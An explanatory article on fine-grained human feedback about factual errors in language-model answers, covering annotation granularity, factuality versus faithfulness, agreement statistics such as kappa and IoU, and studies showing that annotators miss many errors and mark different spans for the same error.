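# Fine-grained factuality feedback: why people struggle to mark which parts of an AI answer are wrong

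## What is fine-grained factuality feedback, and how is its quality measured?

In fine-grained factuality feedback, a person reads an answer from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and marks which words, claims or sentences are false instead of judging the answer as a whole. Developers use the marks to train models to make fewer false statements. Researchers also use them as an answer key when testing software meant to catch such errors. Both uses depend on people marking the right text, and people are rather unreliable at it.

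Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. A user asks a model for the three most common gases in the Earth's atmosphere, and the model replies in four sentences. It describes the atmosphere as a layer of gas held in place by gravity, names nitrogen as the most common gas and oxygen as the next, and ends with "The third most is carbon dioxide." The last sentence is false because the third most common gas is argon.

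An annotator (a person who labels text) can record this mistake in several ways, depending on the task's granularity (the size of the unit they judge).

| Unit judged | What the annotator records about the gas answer |
|---|---|
| Two answers, compared | Another answer to the same question is better than this one |
| Whole answer | A score, such as 2 out of 3 for "mostly accurate" |
| Sentence | Sentences 1 to 3 are correct; sentence 4 is false |
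| Claim | "Nitrogen is the most common gas": true. "Carbon dioxide is the third most common gas": false. And so on for every claim in the answer |
| Span | The words "carbon dioxide", marked as a factual error |

A span is a continuous stretch of text, anything from one word to several sentences. In Wu and colleagues' data, each marked span has an error type, a start position and an end position. Labeling claims takes more preparation because someone must first rewrite the answer as a list of atomic claims, which are short statements with one checkable fact each. Some studies use other units. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) split chatbot answers to medical questions at the line breaks, which gave about eight sections per answer.

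A score for the whole answer can at best show that there is an error somewhere (detection). Sentence labels, claim labels and spans also show where the error is (localisation).

Fine marks are easy to turn into coarse ones, but no similar rule recovers fine marks from coarse ones. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), which pools six datasets of human-marked spans, counts a sentence as bad if any marked span overlaps it. People who give an overall score also seem to be judging something beyond what the finer labels capture. Cecil and Freedman's annotators rated each answer as a whole and then went through it section by section. The correlation between an answer's overall accuracy rating and the share of its sections that contained errors was only −0.39, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

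### From human judgments to a trained model

Most developers still train on the coarsest kind of judgment in the table. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes learning from human preferences as the de facto method for the later stages of training. The standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), runs like this:

1. Workers read two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Their stored choices are the preference data.
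2. Engineers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, and training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the rejected one.
3. The language model writes answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

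Training in step 2 minimises −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)), where R is the reward model's score and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

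For long answers, a preference gives both methods too little information. Wu and colleagues explain that in ordinary RLHF, the last token of the answer gets the whole reward and every earlier token gets zero (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models process text). If the gas answer earns a low score, that score comes after "dioxide" and applies to the true statements about nitrogen and oxygen as much as to the false one about carbon dioxide. The score would be the same if the worker had disliked the needless opening sentence or the style. Over many thousands of examples, the training algorithm can in principle learn which features go with low scores, but longer answers have more features that could explain a score. One way to address this is to give each sentence a separate reward.

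CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) make the same point in terms of information in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, noting that a choice between two answers is one bit. Their annotators compared pairs of long answers and also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, with reasons. On average they marked 4.7 disliked spans per answer. The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair, against 419 for the comparison alone, so most of the effort seems to go into reading, and marking adds fairly little time.

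Whole-answer comparisons are also noisy. One long answer is rarely better than another in every respect, so the worker has to weigh, say, a factual error against an omission. When Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on overall preferences, it picked the answer people preferred in 57.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A model they trained only to judge which answer left out less information reached 70.9%. The comparisons may also be biased. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites evidence that pairwise choices favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers, which is worrying if the assertive answer is the one with the factual error.

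### False, or only unsupported?

Annotators who are told to mark errors need to know what counts as one. The research literature uses two standards that are easy to confuse: factuality, which is whether a statement is true, and faithfulness, which is whether a supplied source text supports the statement, whether or not it is true.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between factuality and faithfulness to a source. In its example, a user gives a model a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and asks where the games took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" would be true but unfaithful to the document, which supports only the false answer "Mars".

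People use "hallucination" for both kinds of failure, and usage varies between groups. Bang and colleagues would restrict it to conflicts with the user's input or the model's training data. Under their definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 and that still names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games is factually wrong but not hallucinating. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several overlapping schemes of this sort and warns that the lack of standard terms makes hallucination rates harder to compare. The broad sense, content that is false or unsupported, is the most useful for reading across studies, provided that one checks which of the two each study measured.

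The choice between faithfulness and factual correctness as the standard can outweigh every other factor. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines both standards for the common case where a benchmark pairs each question with a short reference answer. Under faithfulness, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or if a specific claim is untrue. The two standards give different results when an answer adds a true claim that the reference does not support. If the reference is "argon" and the model writes "argon, at just under 1% of dry air", the answer is factually correct but, strictly speaking, unfaithful.

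Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness, then had AI models label the same answers under differently worded instructions. In one set of 300 answers, the human annotator considered 147 correct. With faithfulness-style instructions, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of those 147 as hallucinated. With instructions that described factual correctness, it flagged only 40, but it also missed 17 bad answers, up from none. Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed (28 wrong flags against 24), so some models evidently applied the vaguer faithfulness-style instructions as the researchers intended.

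Many datasets cited in discussions of factuality measure faithfulness instead. For their "factuality" reward, for example, Wu and colleagues told workers to check facts strictly against supplied passages. If a passage had wrongly named carbon dioxide as the third most common gas, a worker following the rules would have accepted that claim. Of the 6,461 examples that Huang and Lane pooled, about 91% come from tasks with a supplied source, such as summarising a document or answering from a passage. Results from these datasets carry over only partly to factuality, because someone checking factuality has to know the answer or look it up, while someone checking faithfulness has the evidence on the screen.

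### Comparing marks with a reference

Precision and recall compare an annotator's marks with a trusted list of the real errors in a set of answers. Precision is the share of the annotator's marks that are real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that the annotator marked. If ten sentences are false and an annotator marks five sentences, four of them correctly, precision is 80% and recall is 40%.

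Precision and recall can differ widely. Cecil and Freedman compared their first-pass annotators, who label an answer before anyone reviews the labels, with a reference that medical experts had helped to settle. Precision was 87% and recall 21%, so the annotators' flags were usually right, but they missed about four in five of the sections with errors.

The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low unless both are reasonably high. For the annotator who scored 80% and 40%, it is 0.53. Researchers prefer F1 to plain accuracy because errors are rare. In Huang and Lane's collection, about 11% of words fall inside marked spans, so a detector that never marked anything would label about 89% of words correctly, even though its recall would be zero.

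### Comparing annotators with one another

Often no trusted list exists, so researchers report how far annotators agree instead. For spans, the natural measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the amount of text that both annotators marked divided by the amount that either marked. If one annotator marks "carbon dioxide" and another marks the whole sentence, "The third most is carbon dioxide," they share two words out of six, so IoU is 0.33. IoU is also called the Jaccard coefficient, and *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives its relation to F1 as IoU = F1 / (2 − F1). In this example, F1 is 0.5. The two measures always rank pairs of annotators in the same order, but IoU is lower when agreement is partial, so one study's IoU can't be compared directly with another's F1.

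For yes-or-no labels the obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which both annotators gave the same label. It flatters annotators badly when errors are rare. Take two annotators who go through the same 100 sections, each flagging 8 as containing an error, with only 2 flags in common:

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| A passes | 6 | 86 | 92 |
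| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

They agree on 88% of the sections, 2 that both flagged and 86 that both passed. But two people who each flagged 8% of the sections at random would agree nearly as often. Both would flag a section with probability 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, and both would pass it with probability 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.8464, so chance agreement is about 85.3%.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the available room above chance the annotators actually used:

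κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. In the example, κ = (0.880 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.18. If two annotators instead each flagged 50 of the 100 sections and shared 44 flags, they would also disagree on 12 sections and have 88% raw agreement. But their chance agreement would be only 50%, so kappa would be 0.76.

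Medical statisticians call this combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the "kappa paradox" (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*). Kappa can even be negative when raw agreement is high (*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*). Some statisticians consider this a defect and prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and would give the first pair of annotators a score of about 0.86.

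For error marking, though, the low kappa is the more useful figure. The annotators agree about the 86 sections that neither flagged, but they agree on only 2 of the 14 that at least one flagged. The paradox does mean that kappas from datasets with very different error rates are not really comparable.

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead: α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). For the 100 sections it is 0.19, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it works for any number of annotators, even if some skipped items. *K-Alpha Calculator–Krippendorff's Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives the usual rule of thumb that 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor.

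Real data resemble the invented example. The first-pass annotators in Cecil and Freedman agreed on 85% of section judgments, but alpha was only 0.15. At least one annotator saw an error in 2,358 of the paired judgments, and both saw one in only 313 of those (13%).

These agreement measures assess reliability, which is whether raters match each other, not whether they match the truth. *Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts* makes this point about people sorting abstracts, and it also applies to error marking. Two annotators who both mistakenly believe that carbon dioxide is the third most common gas will agree perfectly about the gas answer.

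### Missing an error and misplacing it

Error marking can fail in two ways. An annotator can miss the error, which the recall of 21% suggests is common, or two annotators can notice the same error but disagree on which words it covers. Wu and colleagues had two workers mark each of 300 answers. The workers seldom chose the same span boundaries, but they agreed 92% of the time (uncorrected for chance) on whether a given sentence contained a factual error. In a study by CH-Wang and colleagues, four annotators reached a kappa of 0.47 on which of two answers was better, but their agreement on exact spans was negligible. They were marking likes and dislikes in general and weren't asked to mark every one, so part of the gap reflects what each person chose to mention.

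The overlap scores do not separate these failures. Suppose two annotators both know that the answer should be argon. One marks "carbon dioxide" and the other marks "third most", because carbon dioxide is in the air but does not rank third. Their IoU is zero, as it would be if the second annotator had noticed no error. Annotators who mark different words for the same error need a clearer rule about what to highlight, but when one of them misses the error, somebody needs to look up the composition of the atmosphere.

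## How many factual errors do annotators miss?

To count the errors that annotators miss, researchers can search the same text again and have someone judge whether any newly flagged statements are wrong, or they can plant false statements in a text and check whether annotators mark them.

### A second search of the same answers

Cecil and Freedman searched a second time for errors in a set of 541 answers that three chatbots gave to questions patients or parents might ask about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. For 140 of the answers, they told the chatbot to include a factual error, so the set probably contains more errors than ordinary chatbot output. Twenty people did the first pass: six AI researchers, six students training for medical professions and eight medical professionals. The researchers and students had to find at least one online source for each answer, while the professionals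 could rely on what they already knew.

Most answers had at least two readers, who rarely saw the same problems. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about as low for ratings of whole answers (0.16) as for sections (0.15). Multiple people read 1,741 sections that made a factual claim, and they disagreed about 402 of them. They agreed on the other 1,339, but everyone saw an error in only six of those.

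To look for errors that everyone had missed, Cecil and Freedman gave GPT-5 each section, along with the question and the surrounding text, and asked whether any claim in the section was false. They told it that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one. GPT-5 still flagged 389 sections that no person had flagged, almost as many as the 402 that people had disagreed about.

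All of these sections went to adjudicators, who decide disputed labels after seeing the competing judgments. So did 8 sections that only people had flagged, and 35 where the chatbot should have inserted an error but neither people nor GPT-5 had reported one. That made 834 in total. Two kinds of adjudicator ruled on every section:

- 21 general practitioners, recruited at $130 an hour, judged the section from their own knowledge. They then read the comments of whoever had flagged it and could change their verdict.
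- 156 fact-checkers, recruited at about $30 an hour, also read the comments, but they had to find a source online and copy out the sentences that bore on the claim.

The practitioners found errors in 692 of the 834 sections and the fact-checkers in 596. One of the sections listed both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. GPT-5 had flagged it because ulcerative colitis is limited to the colon and typically doesn't cause them. The practitioner saw nothing wrong at first, but changed the verdict to a major error after reading GPT-5's comment.

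With these rulings as the reference, Cecil and Freedman could work out how many of the errors each first-pass annotator had caught:

| | Recall (practitioners' rulings) | Precision (practitioners' rulings) | Recall (fact-checkers' rulings) | Precision (fact-checkers' rulings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All first-pass annotators | 21% | 87% | 20% | 75% |
| AI researchers | 37% | 90% | 35% | 75% |
| Students | 22% | 89% | 23% | 80% |
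| Medical professionals | 12% | 80% | 11% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 90% | 80% | 90% |

Overall, annotators caught about one in five errors under either set of rulings. Surprisingly, the medical professionals caught the smallest share. The comparison is loose because the groups read different and not quite random subsets of the answers, but the professionals were also the only group not required to look anything up. Their lower recall is consistent with relying on memory, and it suggests that hiring experts is not enough by itself.

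Many of the missed errors were serious. Before seeing any comments, the practitioners judged that 35% of the sections contained a major error, defined as one that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding. Because of how the study was designed, nearly all of these were errors that at least one earlier reader, human or machine, had failed to report.

If Cecil and Freedman had skipped adjudication and trusted only the first-pass labels for the 1,339 sections on which all annotators agreed, they would also have greatly underestimated GPT-5's precision. GPT-5 found five of the six errors in that set, but its precision was 2%, so nearly all its flags would have counted as false alarms. After adjudicators reviewed the flags, its precision was 90%.

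Annotators' overall ratings also failed to reflect many errors, and correlated only weakly with the share of faulty sections. Most of the longer answers that annotators gave the highest possible rating contained at least one faulty section, and several had faults in more than half their sections. When every section of a one- or two-section answer was faulty, the most common rating was "fully accurate".

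### Is one in five too low?

The study makes the annotators look worse than they were, partly because the practitioners who adjudicated their work used a broader definition of error. The first-pass guidelines said that checking references was not part of the task, whereas the practitioners' instructions listed a nonexistent publication as an example of a minor error. Cecil and Freedman would therefore have counted a miss when an annotator followed the guidelines and passed a section with an invented reference. Citations came up in the comments on 21% of the sections that practitioners judged wrong, and missing information in 22%. These sections may also contain other errors, so the percentages can't simply be subtracted from the misses.

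The comments may also have swayed the adjudicators. Practitioners called 65% of the sections wrong before reading the comments and another 20% afterwards. If all of those later verdicts were mistaken, the number of errors would fall by about a quarter and recall would rise from 21% to roughly 27%. The influence could be larger, since adjudicators were told from the start that earlier reviewers had noticed problems, and they could go back and change their first verdict.

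*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of deference among professional translators reviewing lists of errors in machine translations. The researchers added fake errors to the lists by marking one or two words at random as a major mistake. On average, reviewers left 13% of the fake marks untouched in Chinese–English translations and 25% in English–German. Most reviewers did better than average, but one accepted 79%. The fake marks had no explanations, and reviewers might well find a fluent explanation from GPT-5 harder to reject. Still, these average rates are far below the 83% of sections in which the practitioners confirmed an error.

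The adjudicators often disagreed, so their verdicts may not be reliable. Two practitioners judging the same section gave the same verdict in 92 of 114 cases, but 90 of those shared verdicts were "error", which nearly every section received, and alpha was only 0.05. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 137 of 203 sections. Agreement across the two professions was 73%.

Some of the disputes look like real differences in medical judgment. One chatbot answer included the claim that Rocky Mountain spotted fever can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. The fact-checker found no mention of this on the websites of major clinics and ruled it a fabrication, but the practitioner passed it as a possible complication for some people. In another case, the two agreed that a section on diet in cystic fibrosis contained a major error but disagreed about what was wrong. According to the section,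 patients need two to three times the usual calories. The fact-checker found a hospital leaflet that put the extra need at 30–50%, while the practitioner thought the chatbot's figure was right for many children and objected to other details.

With this much disagreement, individual verdicts are not very reliable. The recall figure is more reliable because two professions arrived at 21% and 20% using different methods, one working from clinical experience and the other from published sources.

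However, the study may overstate the annotators' recall, because it counts only errors that someone found. If no annotator and no run of GPT-5 flagged an error, the section usually went into the reference as correct. Cecil and Freedman ran the same prompt nine more times with GPT-5 and nine times with Gemini 3.5 Flash. These runs had lower recall than the original run, at 59% to 74%, and lower precision, at 81% to 83%. But nobody adjudicated the new flags. Since adjudicators upheld 90% of the original flags, some of the new ones counted as false alarms are probably real errors missing from the reference. Adding those errors would lower the annotators' recall further.

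No one has measured the size of these opposing biases, but one would have to be much larger than the other to change the conclusion. An annotator's true recall would be 50% only if nearly 60% of the errors that the adjudicators confirmed were spurious and the annotator had marked none of the spurious ones.

### The same pattern in other data

The reviewers in Riley and colleagues' study also looked for real errors, and some were reviewing their own earlier work without being told. Comparing people with themselves removes the worry that they define errors differently. On the second look, these translators deleted about a tenth of their original marks and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number in Chinese–English and 41% in English–German. So the first pass had caught about 70% to 75% of the errors the same person accepted after the second.

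When they reviewed a colleague's marks instead, they added 55% to 59% and deleted 21% to 25%, so the colleague's first pass had caught somewhat under 60% of the errors on the reviewer's final list. These are translation errors, many of them in grammar or style, and the reviewers had the original text in front of them, so the percentages don't carry over to factual errors in chatbot answers. But they show that even experienced professionals who regularly mark errors miss many by their own standards.

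Cecil and Freedman also tried their method on *MedExpert*, a dataset that other researchers had built. It contains chatbot answers about pregnancy, maternal health and young adults' mental health, and specialists in those fields marked the faulty sentences. Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 on the answers and gave practitioners 124 sections where GPT-5 and the specialists disagreed. GPT-5 had flagged 65 sections that the specialists had not, and the practitioners found errors in 51 of them (78%).

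The 51 vary a lot in importance. One answer made the harmless mistake of saying that a woman usually lies with her feet in stirrups during amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb through a needle in the abdomen. Another described mild bleeding after the procedure as normal, when vaginal bleeding is a reason to call a clinician. The specialists may have passed over some of the trivial errors on purpose, since *MedExpert* focuses on potential clinical harm. Recall can't be calculated either, because the 124 sections were a selection of disagreements and nobody knows how many errors are in the rest of the dataset.

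In the remaining 59 sections, the specialists had marked an error and GPT-5 had not, and the practitioners upheld the specialists in only 32. Either the specialists marked some correct sections as wrong, or the general practitioners missed errors that a specialist would catch. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. In one of the rejected cases, the specialist had objected that a 20-week pregnancy scan cannot detect every abnormality, and the practitioner replied that the answer contained no claim that it could.

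### Crowdworkers and attention

All of these people had some training or a stake in the work. Many annotation projects instead hire crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small payments. The first problem with crowdworkers may be getting them to read carefully.

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in one-line hotel advertisements that a language model had written from longer hotel descriptions. This tests faithfulness, because every claim can be checked against the description on the screen. As precautions, the researchers hired native English speakers from Britain and the United States with approval rates above 90%, ran three pilot studies, and offered a bonus on top of the £8 hourly rate to anyone who passed two attention checks. One check paired a description of a hotel in Dubai with an advertisement promising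 views across the Hudson River to New Jersey.

Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed the check, and the researchers concluded that crowdworkers are unsuited to tasks with long inputs and potentially subjective judgments. The exercise cost almost £800, including pilots. Two of the language models the researchers tried, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, passed the check.

The crowdworkers who failed also marked correct text as wrong. Hotel specialists at the company checked 60 of the marked spans and found no error in 32, or about half. The researchers suspect that people who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as unsupported, although the instructions encouraged them to use the browser's search function. For Cecil and Freedman's annotators, 13% to 25% of marks were wrong.

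Annotators did better on a simpler task. For an earlier set of 120 advertisements, Schmidtová and colleagues had judgments from 30 people per item, who only had to choose between "no errors", "hallucination", "contradiction" and "both". Each person faced one attention check with a prominent hallucination. Removing those who failed left 19 to 22 judgments per item, which implies a pass rate of about two-thirds. The simpler question may not explain the whole difference, since the two exercises also differed in other ways, such as using one check instead of two. Still, the result suggests that the 24% figure reflects the difficulty of the task as well as the annotators themselves.

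### Errors that researchers planted

With planted errors, nobody needs an adjudicator to say what the annotators missed. The researchers know what they put in.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, took 100 short reports on X-rays and other scans and inserted 64 errors into half of them. Some were slips of the keyboard, such as a misspelled term or millimetres for centimetres. Others reversed the meaning, for example by turning "no fracture" into "fracture" or left into right. Three readers had first checked that the reports contained no other mistakes. Twelve radiologists then looked for the errors:

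| Radiologists (four of each) | Share of the 64 errors found | Share of their flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Residents (still in training) | 36% to 53% | 85% to 93% |
| Attending radiologists | 66% to 70% | 84% to 92% |
| Senior radiologists | 72% to 94% | 90% to 97% |

The average across all twelve was 65%. As with the chatbot answers, most flags were correct, and misses were far more common than false alarms. Unlike in Cecil and Freedman's study, experience helped a great deal. The least experienced readers missed even fairly blatant errors. Of the 18 left-right errors in the reports, one resident found only seven and another only five.

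Shen and colleagues also used reports from two other hospitals, since planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. Half of those reports had failed the hospitals' own quality control, and they contained 60 errors. A resident found 62% of the errors and an attending radiologist found 72%, close to the results with planted errors. Shen and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which human readers found between 33% and 69% of the factual errors in reports of head scans.

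Radiologists caught about two-thirds of the errors and annotators of chatbot answers caught a fifth, but the two jobs are quite different. The radiologists were proofreading short texts in their own field, half of which contained an error, and they spent roughly two to three minutes on each. They could spot many of the errors from the report alone, because its description of the scan contradicted its conclusion. Someone reading a chatbot's answer about cystic fibrosis has to know or look up each fact, and the text may show no sign of an error. The radiology results are therefore better read as what trained people can do under favourable conditions.

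Conditions are also favourable when clinicians check notes of their own consultations, because they were usually in the room and remember what the patient said. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded speech, cites a result in which human review cut clinically significant errors in such drafts from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the paper warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

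Lay readers with no such advantages do much worse. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed each of 560 people nine questions with answers from language models. Three answers were true, three contained a minor falsehood and three contained a major one. The researchers had asked the models for each type of answer and then verified the results. Participants rated each answer from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). They rated the true answers highest and the major falsehoods lowest, but the average over all answers was 3.43, on the accurate side of the midpoint, although two-thirds of the answers contained a falsehood. These ratings can't be converted into a share of errors found, since a 3 could mean suspicion or indifference, but they suggest that people believe answers by default. Access to search results lowered the ratings of false answers,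 whether the results came with the answer or participants ran the search themselves.

One planted-error study also recorded whether readers could locate the error. For *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) assembled clinical texts, about half with one error and the rest with none. The errors were substantive, such as a wrong diagnosis or an unsuitable drug. Two doctors went through 569 of the texts and decided whether each contained an error and, if so, which sentence it was in.

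For the two most common types of error, diagnosis and management (the next step in a patient's care), the doctors flagged 69% to 83% of the faulty texts but identified the wrong sentence in only 60% to 69% of them. Some flags must therefore have been right by luck, because the doctor objected to a correct sentence and missed the faulty one. A study that recorded only whether the reader noticed an error would have counted those flags as successes.

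The gap was widest for one doctor on texts drawn from real hospital notes. For 76% of these texts, that doctor correctly judged whether there was an error, but the doctor was also right about the sentence in only 42%. The other doctor's figures were 77% and 71%. The annotators who planted errors in the hospital notes had to make each one contradict at least two other parts of the same note. A reader who notices such a contradiction still has to decide which of the conflicting sentences is false.

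## Why do annotators who see the same error mark different words?

Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903 with her husband Pierre." Three annotators look up the facts. Curie won two Nobel Prizes: she shared the 1903 prize in physics with Pierre and Henri Becquerel, and won the 1911 prize in chemistry alone. All three annotators see that the sentence is false, but they mark different words:

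| Annotator | Words marked | Correction in mind |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Chemistry" | Change "Chemistry" to "Physics" |
| B | "1903 with her husband Pierre" | Change 1903 to 1911 and delete "with her husband Pierre" |
| C | "the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903" | None in particular; Curie did not win that prize |

A and B have no words in common, so their IoU is 0. A and C share one word out of seven (0.14), and B and C share one out of eleven (0.09).

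Curie did win a chemistry prize, win a prize in 1903, and share a prize with Pierre. Only the sentence's combination of these facts is false, and either A's or B's correction fixes it. The location of an error therefore depends on which correction the annotator chooses.

Sometimes the user's question settles which correction to choose. If the user asked what Curie won in 1903, the natural correction is to change "Chemistry" to "Physics". If they asked when she won the chemistry prize, it is to change "1903" to "1911". But if they asked for a short biography, both corrections are equally good. A rule to mark as few words as possible would favour marking "Chemistry" and help annotators agree, but it wouldn't make B wrong.

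Combining the marks by majority vote doesn't help either. The only words that at least two annotators marked are "Chemistry" and "1903". An editor who corrected both would produce the false claim that Curie won the physics prize in 1911 with Pierre, who had died in 1906.

### Other reasons why marks diverge

Annotators who have the same correction in mind may still mark more or less of the surrounding text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* that some people mark only the main noun, while others mark the full noun phrase or even the whole sentence. These choices greatly affect measured agreement when the error is short. For example, "Chemistry" and "the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" share one word out of five, so their IoU is only 0.2.

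Many projects try to prevent these differences with a rule about what to mark. For SHEEP, a dataset of answers to questions about images, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) told annotators to mark only the characters they would have to edit or delete to make the answer correct. They also told them to mark content words rather than words like "the" and "of", and to mark whole sentences only when unavoidable. This works well for a wrong name or number, where everyone would make the same edit, but less well for the following kinds of error.

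Annotators may mark different words when the error lies in the relation between them. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, by Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), includes a model-written summary in which Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin are "both 39 years old". According to the source text, Aldrin was 39 and Armstrong was 38, so an annotator could reasonably mark "both", "39" or "Neil Armstrong". The summary also gives the date of the Moon landing as 16 July 1969, which was the launch date. One annotator might mark the date and another the landing.

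**Omissions.** Even after someone changes "Chemistry" to "Physics", the Curie sentence leaves out Becquerel, who received half of the 1903 prize. An annotator who finds this misleading has no false word to mark. They might mark "with her husband Pierre", the whole sentence or nothing. SHEEP avoids the problem by checking only whether the answer's statements are true of the image, not whether the answer is complete.

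When annotators have to mark where something is missing, they may agree on the place but disagree about its extent. In *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing*, Al Sikaiti and Kochmar (2026) had annotators mark problems in the literature reviews of scientific papers. For one category, missing or unclear connections between the works cited, an F1 score based on overlapping spans was 0.69, but token-level kappa was only 0.33. These are writing problems rather than factual errors, and the figures come from just ten documents, but the gap is what one would expect if annotators noticed the same weak passage and disagreed about where it began and ended.

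Annotators can mark different words when one error follows from another. In one SHEEP item, a user asks in French what the black sheep in a picture is doing. The model answers that it is grazing, then adds that its visibly lowered head indicates that it is busy grazing on the surrounding lawn. All three annotators labelled this an "invention", meaning the answer describes something absent from the picture. The first marked four separate phrases, including "black sheep" and "graze the grass". The second marked two longer stretches, and the third marked the entire answer. Their pairwise IoUs range from 0.54 to 0.66.

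If the sheep isn't there, no small edit makes this answer correct, and it is unclear whether the sheep's lowered head is a second error or part of the first. Mickus and colleagues suspect that annotators react differently to such "snowballing". Annotators agreed more on the type of error when the comparison used each person's first mark rather than their longest, but there could be explanations other than snowballing.

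Annotators can disagree about whether to mark a true detail that elaborates on a false statement. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model says that David Sandberg's first film was *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* and that it won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. Sandberg's first film was *Lights Out*. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, but Steven Soderbergh directed it. An annotator who checks each statement separately would leave the sentence about the prize alone, but one who first corrects the title has to delete it, because *Lights Out* didn't win the Palme d'Or.

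In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) report the same inconsistency in SHEEP. When an answer misidentified something, annotators sometimes also marked correct details that came with the mistake. They also marked some correct statements that were hard to verify from the picture, such as where it was taken. In the second case, the disagreement is about whether the statement is an error at all, because SHEEP's guidelines treat unverifiable additions as hallucinations.

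### How much marks differ in practice

The largest of these datasets is SHEEP, with 20,000 answers in Chinese, English, French and Italian, most of them marked by three annotators. Ehsan and colleagues analysed its training data for SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition to build software that finds false passages in answers about images. Between 80% and 86% of the marked characters, depending on the language, were marked by only one of the three annotators.

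That figure reflects both missed errors and differences in where annotators start and stop marking. In the Curie example, all three annotators saw the error, but nine of the eleven words they marked (82%) were marked by only one person. The figure would also be high if one annotator noticed an error and the other two accepted the answer. In the black sheep item, where all three saw a problem, only 24% of the marked characters were marked by a single annotator. This is only one item, but it suggests that missed errors and disputes over what counts as an error contribute a good deal to the overall figure.

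The marks do follow a pattern, however. Ehsan and colleagues had five vision-language models flag errors in the same answers. On average, 0.11 of the three human annotators had marked a character that no model flagged, and 2.07 had marked a character that all five flagged. Ehsan and colleagues had trained four of the models on other SHEEP annotations, so those models had learned the annotators' habits as well as how to spot errors. Even so, there seems to be a core of text that most people consider wrong, surrounded by text that only some would mark.

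This disagreement also makes the competition's scores hard to interpret. Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* that the best systems reached an average IoU of 0.51 across the four languages. The organisers calculated this score by comparing a system's marks with every character that at least one annotator had marked. Annotator A in the Curie example would score 0.09, despite making the smallest edit that repairs the sentence, while annotator C, who marked seven words, would score 0.64. A system can therefore lose points for marking precisely. The competition's other main scores partly avoid this problem by giving more weight to characters that more annotators marked.

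An earlier competition in the same series, Mu-SHROOM, used text-only questions in 14 languages. The organisers wrote questions based on Wikipedia pages and selected fluent model answers that seemed to contain hallucinations. Annotators could consult Wikipedia while marking the answers. For the IoU score, a character counted as hallucinated if more than half the annotators marked it.

In *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025), one of the competing teams, marked the English validation answers by hand and compared their marks with the official ones. Team members' IoU averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.37 to 0.48. The team's best software scored 0.57 on the same answers.

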